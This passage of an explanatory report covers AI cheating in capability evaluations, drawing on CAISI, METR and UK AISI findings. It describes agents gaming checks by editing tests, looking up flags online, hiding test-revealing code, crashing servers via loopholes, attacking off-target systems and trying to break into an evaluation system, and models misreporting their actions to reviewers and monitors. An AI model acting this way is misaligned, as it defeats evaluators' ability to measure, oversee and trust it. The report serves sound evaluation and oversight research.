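| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the target server without using the intended vulnerability | 4.8% |

These percentages are shares of all transcripts, including failures. If a fifth of the Cybench runs succeeded, 0.3% of all runs would be 1.5% of the successes. The percentages are also lower bounds, because although people confirmed every successful case, CAISI acknowledges that its AI reviewers may have missed others.

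Most of the rates are low, but the cases weren't spread evenly across models. On Cybench, GPT-5 accounted for three of the four cases and o3 for the other. On SWE-bench Verified, where each model attempted 498 problems once, CAISI found two cases of looking up newer code, both by o3. All five cases of passing the tests without a proper fix came from o4-mini. They added one percentage point to its score, five times the pooled rate of 0.2%. A one-point gap between two models is often too small to mean much, but here undeserved successes alone could have produced one.

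On CVE-Bench, the cause was mostly in the tasks. A few of the 15 had loopholes that several models found independently. In one, the agent was supposed to trap a server in an endless loop by exploiting a specific flaw. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with data instead, and the scoring program detected only that the server had stopped responding. Whether this success is spurious depends on the claim it is used to support. It is poor evidence that GPT-4o can exploit software flaws, but the method might not matter to an attacker who only wanted the server offline.

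Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for flag guessing on Cybench tried it on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts. None guessed correctly. Some agents also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which didn't help because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. These failed attempts show how much CAISI's results depended on a few technical protections.

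CAISI responded mostly by changing its tasks. It restricted internet access and added missing rules to its prompts. On CVE-Bench, it now tells agents that causing the required effect without exploiting the described vulnerability ends the task and counts as a failure. CAISI's old Cybench prompt didn't prohibit looking up flags online, so agents that did so broke no stated rule. CAISI found that the clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from its AI reviewers. It was also working to adopt the changes made in a new public version of CVE-Bench, which closes several loopholes.

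CAISI's write-up doesn't include corrected scores for the old runs. Evaluators who want to compare a new model with an older one would need to rerun the older model on the repaired tasks. Otherwise, the older model's score still includes undeserved successes, and the new model may look worse than it is.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The choice of how to treat cheating would have changed most scores only slightly in CAISI's tests, but the result of METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol depended on that choice. METR (2026) detected cheating in it more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass.

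METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. Each makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had attempted the tasks honestly:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Implied result of an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Always fails |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Follows the pattern of the other runs |
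| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Always succeeds |

The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's original chart as four months, so a factor of 24 represents about a year and a half of progress. The choice of estimate also changes the model's ranking. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours it would be far ahead of both, although METR's tasks can't reliably measure time horizons that long.

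Discarding the runs removed several of the most informative long tasks, which left little data to constrain the upper end of the curve. The confidence interval therefore stretched to more than five years of full-time work.

Like a spurious failure, a run in which the model cheated doesn't show whether the model could have done the task as intended. It may have been able to but taken a shortcut because that was quicker, or it may have tried, got stuck and then turned to the shortcut.

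A transcript can sometimes indicate whether the agent could have succeeded without the loophole. If the agent spent hours on the intended approach, ran out of ideas and then went looking for the hidden tests, an honest attempt would probably have failed. If it looked for them in its first few steps, its ability is much less clear. The best evidence would come from closing the loophole and running the task again, as METR's 2024 rule for spurious successes requires. This could take several rounds, since the model may find another shortcut.

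METR normally counts cheating as failure. This gives models no reward for cheating, which is sensible for a public ranking, but in a danger test it may make a capable model look weak. METR's own warning about gaming applies here too, because a low estimate can suit a developer that wants to release a model, and OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR reduced this problem by publishing all three estimates and calling none of them robust. It also wrote that OpenAI's review hadn't led it to change its conclusions.

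METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and development. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on its own time-horizon test, which was inconclusive.

METR also notes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. Like many spurious failures, cheating therefore depends partly on the setup, and another evaluator might get fewer invalid runs from the same model.

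### Attempts to cheat in the UK's cyber tests

In July 2026, the UK institute AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of its own capture-the-flag tests, in which each task has a defined scope and rules. The study reports that every model it examined attempted to cheat in some runs without being prompted to. Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking a system that wasn't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. Some agents tried more than one method in the same run.

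The institute used a language model to monitor each run for cheating and label it. It calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat. The researchers had revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and they estimated how much it missed by testing it on cases of cheating that people had already identified. That is a reasonable check, but it can't measure how well the monitor detects methods that people also overlooked.

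These rates measure attempts, so they don't show how much cheating raised scores. The institute reviews transcripts by hand to make sure that cheating hasn't inflated its published capability results. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. Manual review makes these results more reassuring than unreviewed scores, but the reassurance depends on how well the reviewers spot cheating.

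The researchers also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning wasn't a reliable guide either. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the specific action that the monitor labelled as cheating, and some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. A reviewer who reads only the agent's explanations could therefore easily miss that a success was undeserved, so the commands and their outputs are better evidence.

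Faults that cause spurious failures can also encourage cheating. In one case, the institute had accidentally misconfigured a test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and failed. If it had succeeded and produced the flag, a reviewer who read only failures would have skipped the run, and both the broken task and the break-in could have gone unnoticed.

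Evaluators can deliberately use impossible tasks, because any success on one must be spurious. CAISI describes work by researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, who built unsolvable versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. The UK institute found no clear relationship between capability and cheating in its own tests, and suspects that how developers train a model matters more. Impossible tasks can show which models are most likely to cheat without anyone judging individual transcripts. But they probably overstate how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, where it can also succeed honestly.
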